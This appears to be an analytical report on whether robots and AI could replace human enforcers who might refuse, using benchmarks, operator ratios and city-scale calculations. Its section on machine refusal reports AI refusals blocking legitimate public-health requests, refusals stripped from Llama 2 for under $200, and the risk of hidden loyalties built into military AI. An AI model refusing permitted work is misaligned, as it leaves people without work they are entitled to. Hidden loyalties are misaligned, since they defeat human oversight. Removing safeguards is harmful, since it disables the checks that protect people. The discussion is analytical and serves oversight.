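### What a success rate means over a whole shift

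A guard or patrol officer performs many actions in a row. If each action succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, then

chance of n actions without an error = pⁿ

A robot with a 96 per cent success rate per action has about a 13 per cent chance (0.96⁵⁰) of completing 50 actions without an error. To have a 50 per cent chance, it would need a success rate of 98.6 per cent per action, and to have a 90 per cent chance, it would need 99.8 per cent.

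A robot that can correct its errors is much more likely to finish a long task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that can check whether a step has succeeded and suggest a correction. Suppose each action works 96 per cent of the time, and the robot notices nine failures in ten and retries once with the same chance of success. The effective success rate per action rises to about 99.5 per cent, and the chance of completing all 50 actions rises from 13 to 76 per cent. Retrying helps when a robot drops a bracket, which it can pick up again, but not when it has broken a wrist or an intruder is already inside.

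Failures are often not independent. Suppose a robot never fails in daylight but succeeds at only 92 per cent of actions in the dark. If it works half its shifts at night, its average is 96 per cent, but about half of its 50-action runs will be free of errors, nearly all of them by day. Someone planning a break-in would come at night, so an assessor should look at the worst conditions a robot is likely to face as well as the average.

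The earlier measure of interventions per 100 hours shows how demanding continuous duty is. A robot that performs one important action a minute performs 6,000 in 100 hours. With a 96 per cent success rate, it fails at 240 of them. To fail at only two, it would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent, or one failure in 3,000 actions.

Some robots are getting close to this on narrow tasks. Robots trained with RL-100, a method that starts from human demonstrations and improves through trial and error, completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks. One also ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. By the rule of thumb used for missed intruders, the 1,000 episodes put the average failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but the seven hours only rule out a rate above roughly 43 failures per 100 hours. Showing that a robot fails less than twice per 100 hours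 takes about 150 hours without a failure.

### Matching benchmarks to enforcement tasks

| Test | Recent result | Nearest enforcement task | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts | 96% | Searching a bag | An owner who holds on to it |
| Ember-0, which includes finding a hidden pen | 41.2% over all 16 tasks | Searching clothes or a drawer | Someone wearing the clothes |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% (July) | Searching a room | Occupants, stairs and locked doors |
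| Simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 | Routine work inside a guarded building | Real hardware, and intruders |
| Working safely near people | 43% better near people, base rate not given | Patrol or guarding a gate | Anyone trying to get past |

Almost none of these tests includes a person who resists, so even a perfect score in every row wouldn't show whether a robot could arrest people or disperse crowds. The omission is understandable, since the companies' customers want robots that help with parts and laundry.

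Results are even scarcer for longer jobs and for moving among people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household activities that often take many steps. These tasks are probably the best available stand-in for searching a house, since both involve going from room to room, opening things and remembering where one has looked. But household benchmarks do not include anyone deliberately hiding objects from the robot.

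The safety tests reward behaviour that would be a fault in a guard. Parada reports that the Gemini planning model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. This protects workers in a factory, but it would also let anyone halt a robot guarding a gate by walking up to it. A government could presumably switch the feature off, but then the published safety results would no longer apply to its robots. As robots score better on working near people, they may therefore become more useful in public places without becoming any better at controlling the people there.

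Touch is another gap. The roboticist in Scientific American designed household challenges that he expected would require a sense of force, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. This is a reason to be cautious about declaring a skill impossible without a particular sensor, but it is weak evidence about restraining people. A robot can watch a key turn but may not be able to see how hard it is pressing on somebody's chest.

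An assessor also needs to know more than a robot's success rate. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* judges robots by reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and whether a skill transfers to other settings. It leaves out scripted and remotely driven machines, which still make up the large majority of industrial robots in use. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring autonomy, but a ruler might be content with robots that a few loyal operators control remotely, so low scores on these benchmarks do not rule out replacing soldiers and police.

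### What driverless cars show about tests and real streets

Driverless cars have operated among the public far more than any humanoid robot has. Waymo, the largest American operator, provides more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

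On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

Both sets of facts can be true, because injury crashes per mile measure what usually happens, and a freeway closure improvised by officers is unusual. Such scenes matter more for policing than their frequency suggests, because a police robot would work mainly at cordons, accidents and protests, where people keep changing the rules on the spot. A car that cannot tell that a line of patrol cars means "stop" has a similar problem to a robot that cannot tell which side of a cordon a person is allowed on.

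The pause also shows how one discovered weakness can stop a whole fleet at once. When a few human officers misread a road closure, the rest keep working. A ruler could ignore a regulator and keep the machines running, but opponents could still exploit the weakness.

The comparison has limits. Cars move fast and carry passengers, so a company has good reasons to suspend them that would not apply to a slow patrol robot. But roads are also much more orderly than a riot or a stranger's flat, because they have lanes, signs and published rules.

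### Armed humanoids in demonstrations

The American start-up Foundation promotes its humanoid, Phantom, for military use. Phantom appears to have no published success rate on any standard benchmark, so an assessor has to ask what a demonstration of it can establish. An armed humanoid attracts much more attention than a success rate on a task such as folding trousers, and many people will take it as a sign that robot soldiers have arrived.

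A company's demo video can show that a robot is able to do a task at least once, but it gives little evidence of how often the robot succeeds, because the company chooses which attempt to show. If a robot succeeds 32 per cent of the time, as the July model did with the dustpan, a company that films ten attempts has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.68¹⁰) of recording at least one success.

A demonstration may also hide human help. Viewers often cannot tell whether software or a remote operator moved the arms, or whether someone stood just out of shot to catch the robot if it fell. Before giving a clip any weight, an assessor should ask the company how many attempts it made and who or what controlled the robot, and should request an unedited recording. The company has every reason to provide these if its answers are good.

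A humanoid carrying a weapon is relatively weak evidence that robots could replace soldiers or police. Tracked robots already carry heavy machine guns in Ukraine, so an armed humanoid adds little to machines' ability to use lethal force, though its legs and hands might get it up stairs and through doors. A humanoid that could safely take hold of someone with empty hands would be a much more important development.

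Armed demonstrations are better evidence about intentions. A demonstration shows that a company expects armies to be interested, and a purchase afterward would show that an army was interested.

### Results that should change an assessment

How far a result should move an assessor depends on how much more likely it would be if robots really were close to replacing enforcers. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if replacement is close ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

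Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that robots could guard a public building unaided within two years. A new record for folding laundry would be likely either way. It might be 1.2 times as likely if guarding were close, which would raise the estimate only to about 12 per cent. A successful test with intruders who fight back might be five times as likely if guarding were close, which would raise the estimate from 10 to about 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, but choosing them makes an assessor think about whether a surprising result is also relevant.

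| Result | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Robots search 50 buildings they have never entered, with stairs, clutter and locked doors | Shows that the skill transfers beyond a prepared site |
| Testers refuse, block, grab and mislead the robots, and outsiders publish how often they succeed | Measures the people whom current tests leave out |
| Robots work for 150 hours without help, through nights and rain | Shows that few attendants are needed |
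| A robot restrains struggling adults and lets go when they are in distress | Addresses the weakest task |
| Scores stay high after opponents have had a month to practise | Shows that people cannot easily learn the robots' weaknesses |

The last result deserves more attention because benchmarks usually keep their scenes fixed or vary them at random, while a population under occupation would study the machines every day. If a robot scores 90 per cent in the first week and 50 per cent in the fifth, assessors should use the 50 per cent score.

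If language models kept improving at household tasks for two more years but got no better at dealing with people who resist, that would suggest enforcement depends on something the general benchmarks do not measure. Nobody can tell yet, because hardly anyone has tested this.

### From a good score to a working force

Driverless cars took a long time to go from tests to ordinary use. Six completed a mock city course in a Pentagon-sponsored race in 2007. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020 and began offering public freeway rides in 2025, but California stopped the freeway rides a year later. If police robots took as long, an assessor would have well over a decade of warning.

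Robot soldiers and police might not take as long to develop as self-driving cars did. Waymo had to satisfy regulators and passengers, while a ruler who tolerates injuries could skip years of testing. Robot makers can also start from general AI models that did not exist in 2007. Playground projects that, if the pace since September continues, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12.

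That would be remarkable, but the robot would still not match a guard. At 90 per cent per task, the chance of completing 50 tasks in a row is about half of one per cent. If each task took five minutes, an hour of work would cost $144, more than three times the $45 for an officer in the earlier example. Costs may well fall, but a ruler would also have to buy the robots, build depots and train operators, and better models would not speed up those steps much. Many of the machines for watching and warning already exist, so the lead time for those tasks could be months. Arrests have no benchmark, so there is no starting point for measuring their lead time.

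Forecasts based on past scores have a poor record in this field. In August 2026, the share of tasks the best system reliably completed was 25 per cent and rising by eight points a year. At that rate it would have taken a little over two years to reach 43 per cent, but it got there by November. Deciding in advance which results would trigger a new assessment is therefore safer than setting a date for the next one.

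## Counting the people who can still refuse

Better AI models reduce the number of people a robot needs, but every police or military fleet in use today still needs some. An assessor can easily miss most of these people, because a video of a robot on patrol shows only the robot.

### Everyone a fleet depends on

Commanders give a fleet its orders, and remote operators drive the robots or help them when they get stuck. Other people charge batteries, load tear gas or ammunition, and repair whatever breaks. Engineers keep the radio network and the power supply running. Companies supply spare parts and software, often from another country.

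These people can greatly outnumber the operators. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including ground crews and the analysts who studied its video. Small ground robots need much less support, but in Ukraine they often cover only the last stretch of a delivery. Bidochko describes trucks taking supplies to distribution points, and pickups or all-terrain vehicles carrying them closer to the front, so one robot delivery can depend on several drivers. No Ukrainian unit appears to have published how many people it has per robot, and the earlier figure of six people for the robot that covered a position for 45 days was only an estimate.

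To find everyone who can still refuse, an assessor can follow a single robot for a week and record each person who gives it an instruction, handles it, or controls something it cannot work without.

### How many robots one person can supervise

For operators, the most important number is fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula that simplifies to

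fan-out = time a robot can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes + 1

If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise eleven robots, because the operator can spend a minute on each of the other ten while the first works alone. A robot under direct remote control can hardly work alone at all, so its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is about 1.

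The formula gives an upper limit. An operator with eleven robots has no spare time. Olsen and Goodrich note that each interaction takes longer as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Operators also have to guess how long they can safely ignore a robot. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can manage, and that the overestimate grows as operators' guesses get worse.

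Fan-out also depends on how the people around the robots behave. During an uprising, protesters would block the robots' way, and each problem would take longer to solve. If a robot could work alone for only two minutes and then needed two minutes of an operator's attention, fan-out would fall from 11 to 2. A fleet of 1,100 robots that needed 100 operators on a quiet day would then need 550.

### Ratios from trials and working fleets

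Published ratios range from about two robots per person to more than 100, partly because the studies measure different things. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, from a search-and-rescue task in which people directed one robot, with and without planning software. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study of simulated search robots, in which adding more robots eventually brought little benefit. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a Pentagon-funded exercise at a US Army urban training site. One commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold.

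*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help a single robot that was learning to handle objects, and estimated how much help ten would need. It did not run several robots together, and an average doesn't show how many would need help at once. The remaining figures come from fleets in operation and the rules that govern them. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* covers drones, Waymo reports on its driverless cars, and Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* describes a Chinese rule that regulators have since loosened.

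| Setting | Robots per person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 1.7, or 2.3 with planning software | *Plan or not* |
| Chinese driverless cars, former rule | About 3 | Human Progress |
| Drones | Up to 4 | Skydio |
| Simulated search | About 8 | *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* |
| Robots learning to handle objects | 32 to 118, estimated | *Reverse to Advance* |
| Waymo's cars | About 43 | Waymo |
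| Mixed swarm in an exercise | 100 | Adams and colleagues |

Waymo's ratio is based on about 70 remote agents on duty in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If cars in motion average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 per agent. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 336 employees, at 4.8 per post, not counting the people who charge, clean and repair the cars.

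Outsiders cannot work out the true fan-out of driverless cars without knowing how often remote staff intervene. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose this, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Several said their cars are often designed to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, if the cars cannot contact remote staff in time. A walkout by those staff could therefore strand more and more cars as they ran into problems.

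A surge in requests for help can have a similar effect even when everyone is at work. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests that some blocked junctions while they waited. An uprising would probably cause a similar surge.

A fan-out figure can leave out people whom a police drone programme needs. The programmes that CJTTEC describes also need people to choose the calls and watch the video, and would still need all of them if one pilot could fly four drones. DroneXL (2026) reports that Skydio won approval for multi-drone flights in March, but Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that American regulators still review such flights by public safety agencies case by case.

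### Whether a smaller workforce is easier to control

A ruler who needs 100 operators instead of 1,000 officers has fewer people to win over, and can pick the most loyal. Distance may also make it easier for operators to obey. In Milgram's original experiments, 65 per cent of participants went on to the strongest apparent shock when the victim was in another room, but only 30 per cent did when they had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When somebody else gave the shocks and the participant only helped with another part of the task, over 90 per cent continued to the end. People who charge batteries or load gas canisters are in a similar position.

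But only about 20 per cent obeyed fully when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Remote operators may therefore be most obedient in a control room, with the crowd far away and a supervisor behind them. They might find it easier to refuse if they worked from home, away from the supervisor.

Specialists are also harder to replace than guards, and one refusal can stop many machines. Suppose each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 officers, about 80 to 120 would probably refuse, and the rest could carry on. If a fleet depends on five specialists who have no substitutes, the chance that all five obey is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the ruler trains a second person for each job, the chance that at least one person obeys in every job rises to 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent.

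Refusals are unlikely to be independent, though. In another of Milgram's experiments, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only 10 per cent of the real participants continued to the end. If a few operators walked out of a shared control room, many of their colleagues might follow.

### What drone crews have done

Drone crews work far from danger, but they may watch the same person for days before a strike and then see the bodies. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent had symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2013 study of Air Force medical records found that drone pilots had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for factors such as age and experience. So distance does not seem to protect crews from distress,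 although most did not report severe symptoms.

Distress is also different from refusal. Exhausted operators may leave the service, which raises the staffing factor, but carry out every order until then. In 2015 four Air Force veterans of the American drone programme publicly urged President Obama to reconsider it, arguing that killing civilians helped Islamic State to recruit, but the strikes continued.

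People who work at screens do sometimes refuse. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, announced they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected partly to the use of private information to pressure people into becoming informers. The unit, which has thousands of members, kept working.

None of these crews had orders to attack fellow citizens in their own city. Operators given such orders might know people in the crowd, and would go home to their neighbours after each shift. There seems to be no good evidence on how many would obey.

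### Refusal by machines and their makers

Designers could also build military AI that refuses illegal orders, a proposal known as law-following AI. If this worked, and a commander ordered robots to fire on peaceful protesters, every robot would refuse at once.

Designers have to decide what the robots do when the law and the commander conflict. Forethought describes an imaginary army that trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't make clear which comes first, and some of the robots then carry out illegal orders. A ruler who controls parliament and the courts could also make such orders legal, and then even robots that put the law first would obey them.

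Developers can use contract terms, called usage policies, to forbid uses that the law allows. The main test of these policies so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how it began. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for many kinds of intelligence work and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

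Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, an objection that better models might remove. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Law-following AI would not help with this, because the surveillance might be lawful.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

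The courts have since disagreed. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Many people would agree that elected leaders, not a company, should control how an army fights.

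Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

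### When a machine's refusal counts

A refusal limits a ruler only if the ruler cannot remove it in time. Anthropic's usage policy was a weak limit by this standard. The California court found that the policy was purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. If officials had secretly broken the contract, Claude might have kept working.

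Training an AI model to refuse certain requests can directly block a user. Stanciuc reports the appeals court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Built-in refusals can therefore obstruct legitimate work too, and the developer can often remove them.

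People who have their own copy of an AI model can remove its refusals. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to remove nearly all the refusals from a large version of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download. Many enforcement machines, such as remotely flown drones that drop tear gas, would have no refusals to remove because they don't need an AI model that can judge an order.

A ruler can also change suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and even the California ruling leaves the department free to choose among them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials ordered the removal of the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. On that schedule, the refusal would delay a determined government by up to six months. The delay could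 matter a great deal in a crisis lasting a week, but only if the software stopped working at once.

Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers. This would make it harder for one company to control the whole force by building a hidden loyalty into its AI, but it would also make a supplier that refuses easier to replace. A supplier's refusal would be stronger if every supplier had to build in the same limits and no leader alone could switch those limits off.

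An assessor should count only the people who can still refuse, and record refusals by machines separately, along with how long it would take to remove each one. A machine's refusal does almost nothing to constrain a ruler who could replace its model in an afternoon.

### Calculating the count for a fleet

For each job, the assessor multiplies the number of people on duty by the staffing factor, then adds up the results:

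residual human count = sum over all jobs of (people on duty × staffing factor)

The next table applies this to 1,100 robots that each guard one post around the clock, with a staffing factor of 4.8. The six-week training time for operators is Zinkevych's upper figure for civilian recruits in Ukraine. The other figures are invented.

| Job | On duty | On the payroll | Fleet can work without them for | Time to replace them |
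|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | 100 | 480 | Minutes | Six weeks |
| Officers who answer alarms | 40 | 192 | Until someone resists | Months |
| Battery changers | 20 | 96 | Two hours | One day |
| Repairers | 10 | 48 | Two weeks | Three months |
| Network and power engineers | 10 | 48 | Days | Three months |
| Software and parts staff | 5 | 24 | Three months | Six months |
| Commanders | 5 | 24 | Hours | One day |
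| Total | 190 | 912 | | |

Staffing the same posts with humans would take 5,280 guards, not counting their supervisors and support staff, so the residual human ratio is about 0.17. If an uprising reduced fan-out from 11 to 2, the fleet would need 2,640 operators on the payroll. That would raise the human count to 3,072 and the ratio to 0.58, even if no more officers were needed to answer alarms.

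The last two columns matter as much as the total, because people have real power to refuse when replacing them takes longer than the fleet can work without them. Battery changers could stop the robots for most of a day, but the ruler could send soldiers to do their job the next day. Parts suppliers would take much longer to replace, but a ruler with a year's spares could ignore them for that year. A loyal core of 1,000 people would also not be enough to fill these 912 jobs if nearly all of the 1,000 were infantry.

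The assessor should also work out how few people could stop the fleet. Suppose three engineers at a time could keep the network and power running in an emergency. Staffing those three positions around the clock takes 15 people, so the fleet could keep going if 15 of the 48 engineers obeyed, and would eventually stop if 34 refused. If human guards staffed the 1,100 posts instead, about 2,640 of them would have to refuse before even half the posts were empty. The ruler therefore has far fewer people to win over after switching to robots, but 34 refusals are now enough to stop the fleet.

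Written estimates of training time may be wrong, so a force could test them with a walkout drill at a closed site. Evaluators would send home everyone who does one job, without warning, and forbid them to answer their phones. Substitutes from elsewhere in the force would take over, and the evaluators would measure how long the robots took to return to 90 per cent of their normal performance. If the robots recovered within a few days, a refusal by that group would only delay the ruler. The drill should then remove two groups at once, such as the operators and the network engineers, because substitutes often rely on colleagues in other jobs who still know how the system works.

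## Combining the measures into one judgement

An assessor has to combine the counts of enforcers, machines and operators in one calculation to judge whether a ruler could manage without the people who refuse. An invented city of 10 million, for example, would need 20,000 to 200,000 enforcers at 2 to 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, roughly the range from everyday policing to a counterinsurgency like Malaya's.

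### Two cases for one city

In the first case, a quarter of the police have stopped work, and the government wants machines to keep ordinary, lawful policing going. In the second, the same government is trying to put down a mass uprising and does not mind if its machines injure harmless people.

| Assumption | Ordinary policing | Repression (range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers required | 20,000 | 100,000 (40,000–200,000) | 2 per 1,000; 10 per 1,000 (4–20) |
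| Loyal core | 15,000 | 15,000 (5,000–30,000) | Invented |
| Share of the work machines take over | 8% | 40% (20–60%) | British police time; a guess |
| Residual human ratio for that work | 0.2 | 0.6 (0.2–1.0) | The earlier fleet of 1,100 guard robots, on a quiet day and in an uprising |
| People per post | 4.8 | 4.8 | A 35-hour week |
| Machines available | No limit | No limit | Invented, and generous |

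The 8 per cent is the share of police time in England and Wales that goes on visible patrol and on guarding scenes and hospital patients. The loyal core is the same size in both cases to keep the comparison simple, although in reality more officers will direct traffic than fire on a crowd. The number of people the government still needs is

people still needed = enforcers required × (1 − share × (1 − ratio))

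For ordinary policing, machines take over the work of 1,600 officers (about 333 posts), or 8 per cent of police work, but need 320 people to support them. The city still needs 18,720 people and has 15,000, so the machines have closed only about a quarter of the original gap of 5,000. They would have to take over 31 per cent of police work to close all of it. Even 8 per cent is a generous estimate, because a patrol robot cannot deal with the trouble it finds.

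For repression, the assessor also has to guess how the work divides between tasks.

| Work | Enforcers required | Work machines take over | Posts machines fill | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding sites | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,170 | 12,000 |
| Closing roads and running checkpoints | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,080 | 16,000 |
| Clearing streets | 30,000 | 10,000 | 2,080 | 26,000 |
| Arrests, searches and detention | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
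| Total | 100,000 | 40,000 | 8,330 | 84,000 |

The government is 69,000 people short. Filling those posts would take 20,000 to 50,000 machines, at 2.4 to 6 per post. Buying more machines would not solve the problem. Even if machines did all the work, with a residual human ratio of 0.2, they would still need 20,000 people, and only 15,000 are loyal.

Tolerating errors reduces the number of people this government needs by only 8,000. A lawful government facing the same uprising would need 92,000 people if it could use machines only to guard sites. If the injuries brought enough people onto the streets to raise the required force by a tenth, the advantage would be gone.

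### Which assumption matters most

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Shortfall at the low value | Shortfall at the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers required | 18,600 | 153,000 | 134,400 |
| Residual human ratio | 53,000 | 85,000 | 32,000 |
| Loyal core | 79,000 | 54,000 | 25,000 |
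| Share machines take over | 77,000 | 61,000 | 16,000 |

The number of enforcers required matters most by far, partly because its range is so wide. If the assessor could narrow that range to between 90,000 and 110,000, the difference would fall to about 17,000, and the human ratio would matter most. The number required depends on how many residents resist, not on the machines, so it makes sense to study past protests in the city first. Counting operators and repairers comes next. The machines' capabilities come last, although they get most of the publicity.

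Changing one assumption at a time doesn't show how the assumptions interact. For example, if every machine needs as many people as it replaces, it makes no difference how much work machines take over. The assessor should also try every combination of the low and high values. There are 16, and the government succeeds in only one, where it needs just 40,000 enforcers, has a core of 30,000, and has machines that do 60 per cent of the work and need few people to support them. Without machines, it would be 10,000 people short in that case and would fail.

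The 16 combinations are not equally likely, so one success among them does not mean a probability of one in 16. The calculation also treats people as interchangeable, but in the successful case 4,800 members of the loyal core have to operate and maintain machines, which most infantry cannot do.

### Reporting a table instead of a score

Combining these measures into a single index of "robotic repression capacity" could disguise serious failings on some of them. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, gives this warning about indices in general, but does not take a side in the long dispute over whether to use them. Supporters think a single figure can capture something real and attract policymakers' attention. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine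 them as arbitrary.

For enforcement, the opponents have the better case, since more patrolling cannot make up for an inability to arrest anyone. The OECD considers both ordinary and geometric averages unsuitable when an analyst does not allow strength on one measure to offset weakness on another. A table with a few plain categories avoids this offsetting, though it hides differences within each category.

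In the next table, "trials" includes isolated uses in the field, and "with people" means that somebody still has to finish the job or stand by to do it. The highest category, "in use without people", is missing because no task has reached it.

| Task | Lawful standard | Standard that tolerates error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | In routine use with people | In routine use with people | Police drones, with staff watching the video |
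| Patrol | In routine use with people | In routine use with people | Singapore's robots, with officers to respond |
| Guard a gate | Not shown | Shown in trials | A Ukrainian robot closed a junction but let nobody through |
| Stop and identify | Not shown | Not shown | Hangzhou's robots cannot stop a rider who refuses |
| Search | Not shown | Not shown | Tests use objects, without an unwilling owner |
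| Disperse | Not shown | Shown in trials | Gas drones in Gaza, India and Albania, beside large human forces |
| Arrest and restrain | Not shown | Not shown | Officers or police dogs still do it |
| Transport | Not shown | Shown in trials | A few surrendered soldiers followed drones to their captors |
| Detain | Not shown | Not shown | No known case |
| Hold an area | Not shown | Not shown | Machines have denied ground to an enemy but governed nobody |

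The city calculation assumed that machines could do half the work of closing roads and a third of the work of clearing streets. As this table shows, that is well beyond what any trial has demonstrated, so the figure of 84,000 rests on a generous estimate of what machines can do.

Suppose an assessor still wanted a single score and gave each task between 0 points, for "not shown", and 3, for "in use without people". By the lawful standard, machines would get 4 points out of 30, or 13 per cent. If the assessor then split "watch" into watching streets, buildings and crowds, the score would rise to 8 out of 36, or 22 per cent, although no machine had improved. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, and notes that giving every item equal weight is still a choice of weights.

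### Benchmarks and field evidence

Only field evidence should move a task into one of the two "in use" categories. A benchmark result should instead affect how soon the assessor tests the task again. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on real robot arms in two months. That is a good reason to repeat a search trial this winter instead of next year, though it doesn't show that a robot can search an unwilling person.

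The need for early warning is an argument for giving benchmarks more weight. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) argues that it may be too late to shape a technology's applications once it is in use, so governments need warning of unintended uses beforehand. But governments can act on a benchmark, by drafting a law or arranging a trial, without recording a capability that nobody has seen.

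Field evidence can also mislead. It goes out of date, so the failure of New York's subway robot in 2023 is weak evidence about a robot running a 2026 model. For judging police work, evidence from another setting, such as the front in Ukraine, is closer to a benchmark result than to a trial on a city street. A lack of field evidence also doesn't show that a task is impossible, since for several tasks there is no public sign that anyone has tried.

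### Commercial or coercive

The city's police might one day order thousands of robots, and the order could have more than one explanation. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of a technique that intelligence analysts use, recommends listing the signs expected under each explanation and then tracking how many signs on each list appear. The most useful signs distinguish between explanations, and Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, calls these signs diagnostic.

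| Sign | Commercial build-up | Coercive build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | Rises | Rises |
| Links to police computers | Likely | Likely |
| Location | Near accidents, thefts and customers | Near palaces, broadcasters and barracks |
| Operators | Local staff of the police or a contractor | People from loyal regions, who answer to the ruler's office |
| Published hours and faults | Likely, to attract buyers | Unlikely |
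| Exercises | Break-ins and lost children | Crowds that refuse to leave, and police who fail to turn up |

The first two rows are not diagnostic. An executive at AiMOGA, a Chinese robot maker, told Reuters that police robots sold abroad would have to fit into local law-enforcement IT systems, but the same would be true of harmless traffic robots. The last row is probably the most diagnostic, because a seller of patrol robots has little reason to practise for a day when the police are absent, though a government might do so to prepare for a police strike.

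The number of machines is evidence of intent when it exceeds any ordinary need. Drawing on 30 years as a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense, Grabo argues in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a country that suddenly builds up massive forces, beyond any legitimate defensive requirement, probably intends to use them. The city calculation gives a rough equivalent for police robots. Ordinary policing could use machines at about 333 posts, which would require 800 to 2,000 machines. An order for 20,000 would be ten times the upper figure and enough to start filling the posts in the repression case.

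By this test, China's traffic robots look like a commercial product. AsiaOne reports that SUPCON had nearly 50 of them in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. They stand at junctions, and the company advertises what they do.

Several signs together can seem stronger evidence than they are. Suppose an assessor starts with a 5 per cent chance that a build-up is coercive. An exercise without police is four times as likely if the build-up is coercive as if it is not, and the use of operators from loyal regions is three times as likely. Multiplying the odds by both ratios raises the estimate to 39 per cent. But if the operators came from those regions only because the exercise needed extra staff, the second sign adds almost nothing, and the estimate should be about 17 per cent.

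### How the inputs mislead

| Mistake | How it shows | Effect on the city assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a vendor's claims | Logged hours fall far short of advertised hours | 333 posts need about 10,300 robots instead of 730 |
| Trusting a staged demonstration | Success falls when outsiders choose the place and the opponents | The share of work is 40%, not 60%, so the government needs 8,000 more people |
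| Missing remote operators | Robots stop when testers cut the radio link | A ratio of 0.2 becomes 1.0, so it needs 32,000 more people |
| Counting machines without repair | Many machines sit in workshops | If half are out of service, 20,000 machines fill about 4,170 posts instead of 8,330 |
| Treating assistance as replacement | The work stops when officers leave | The government seems to need 60,000 people instead of 84,000 |
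| Missing a secret programme | Unexplained depots, training courses or power connections | The government needs fewer people than the assessor thinks |

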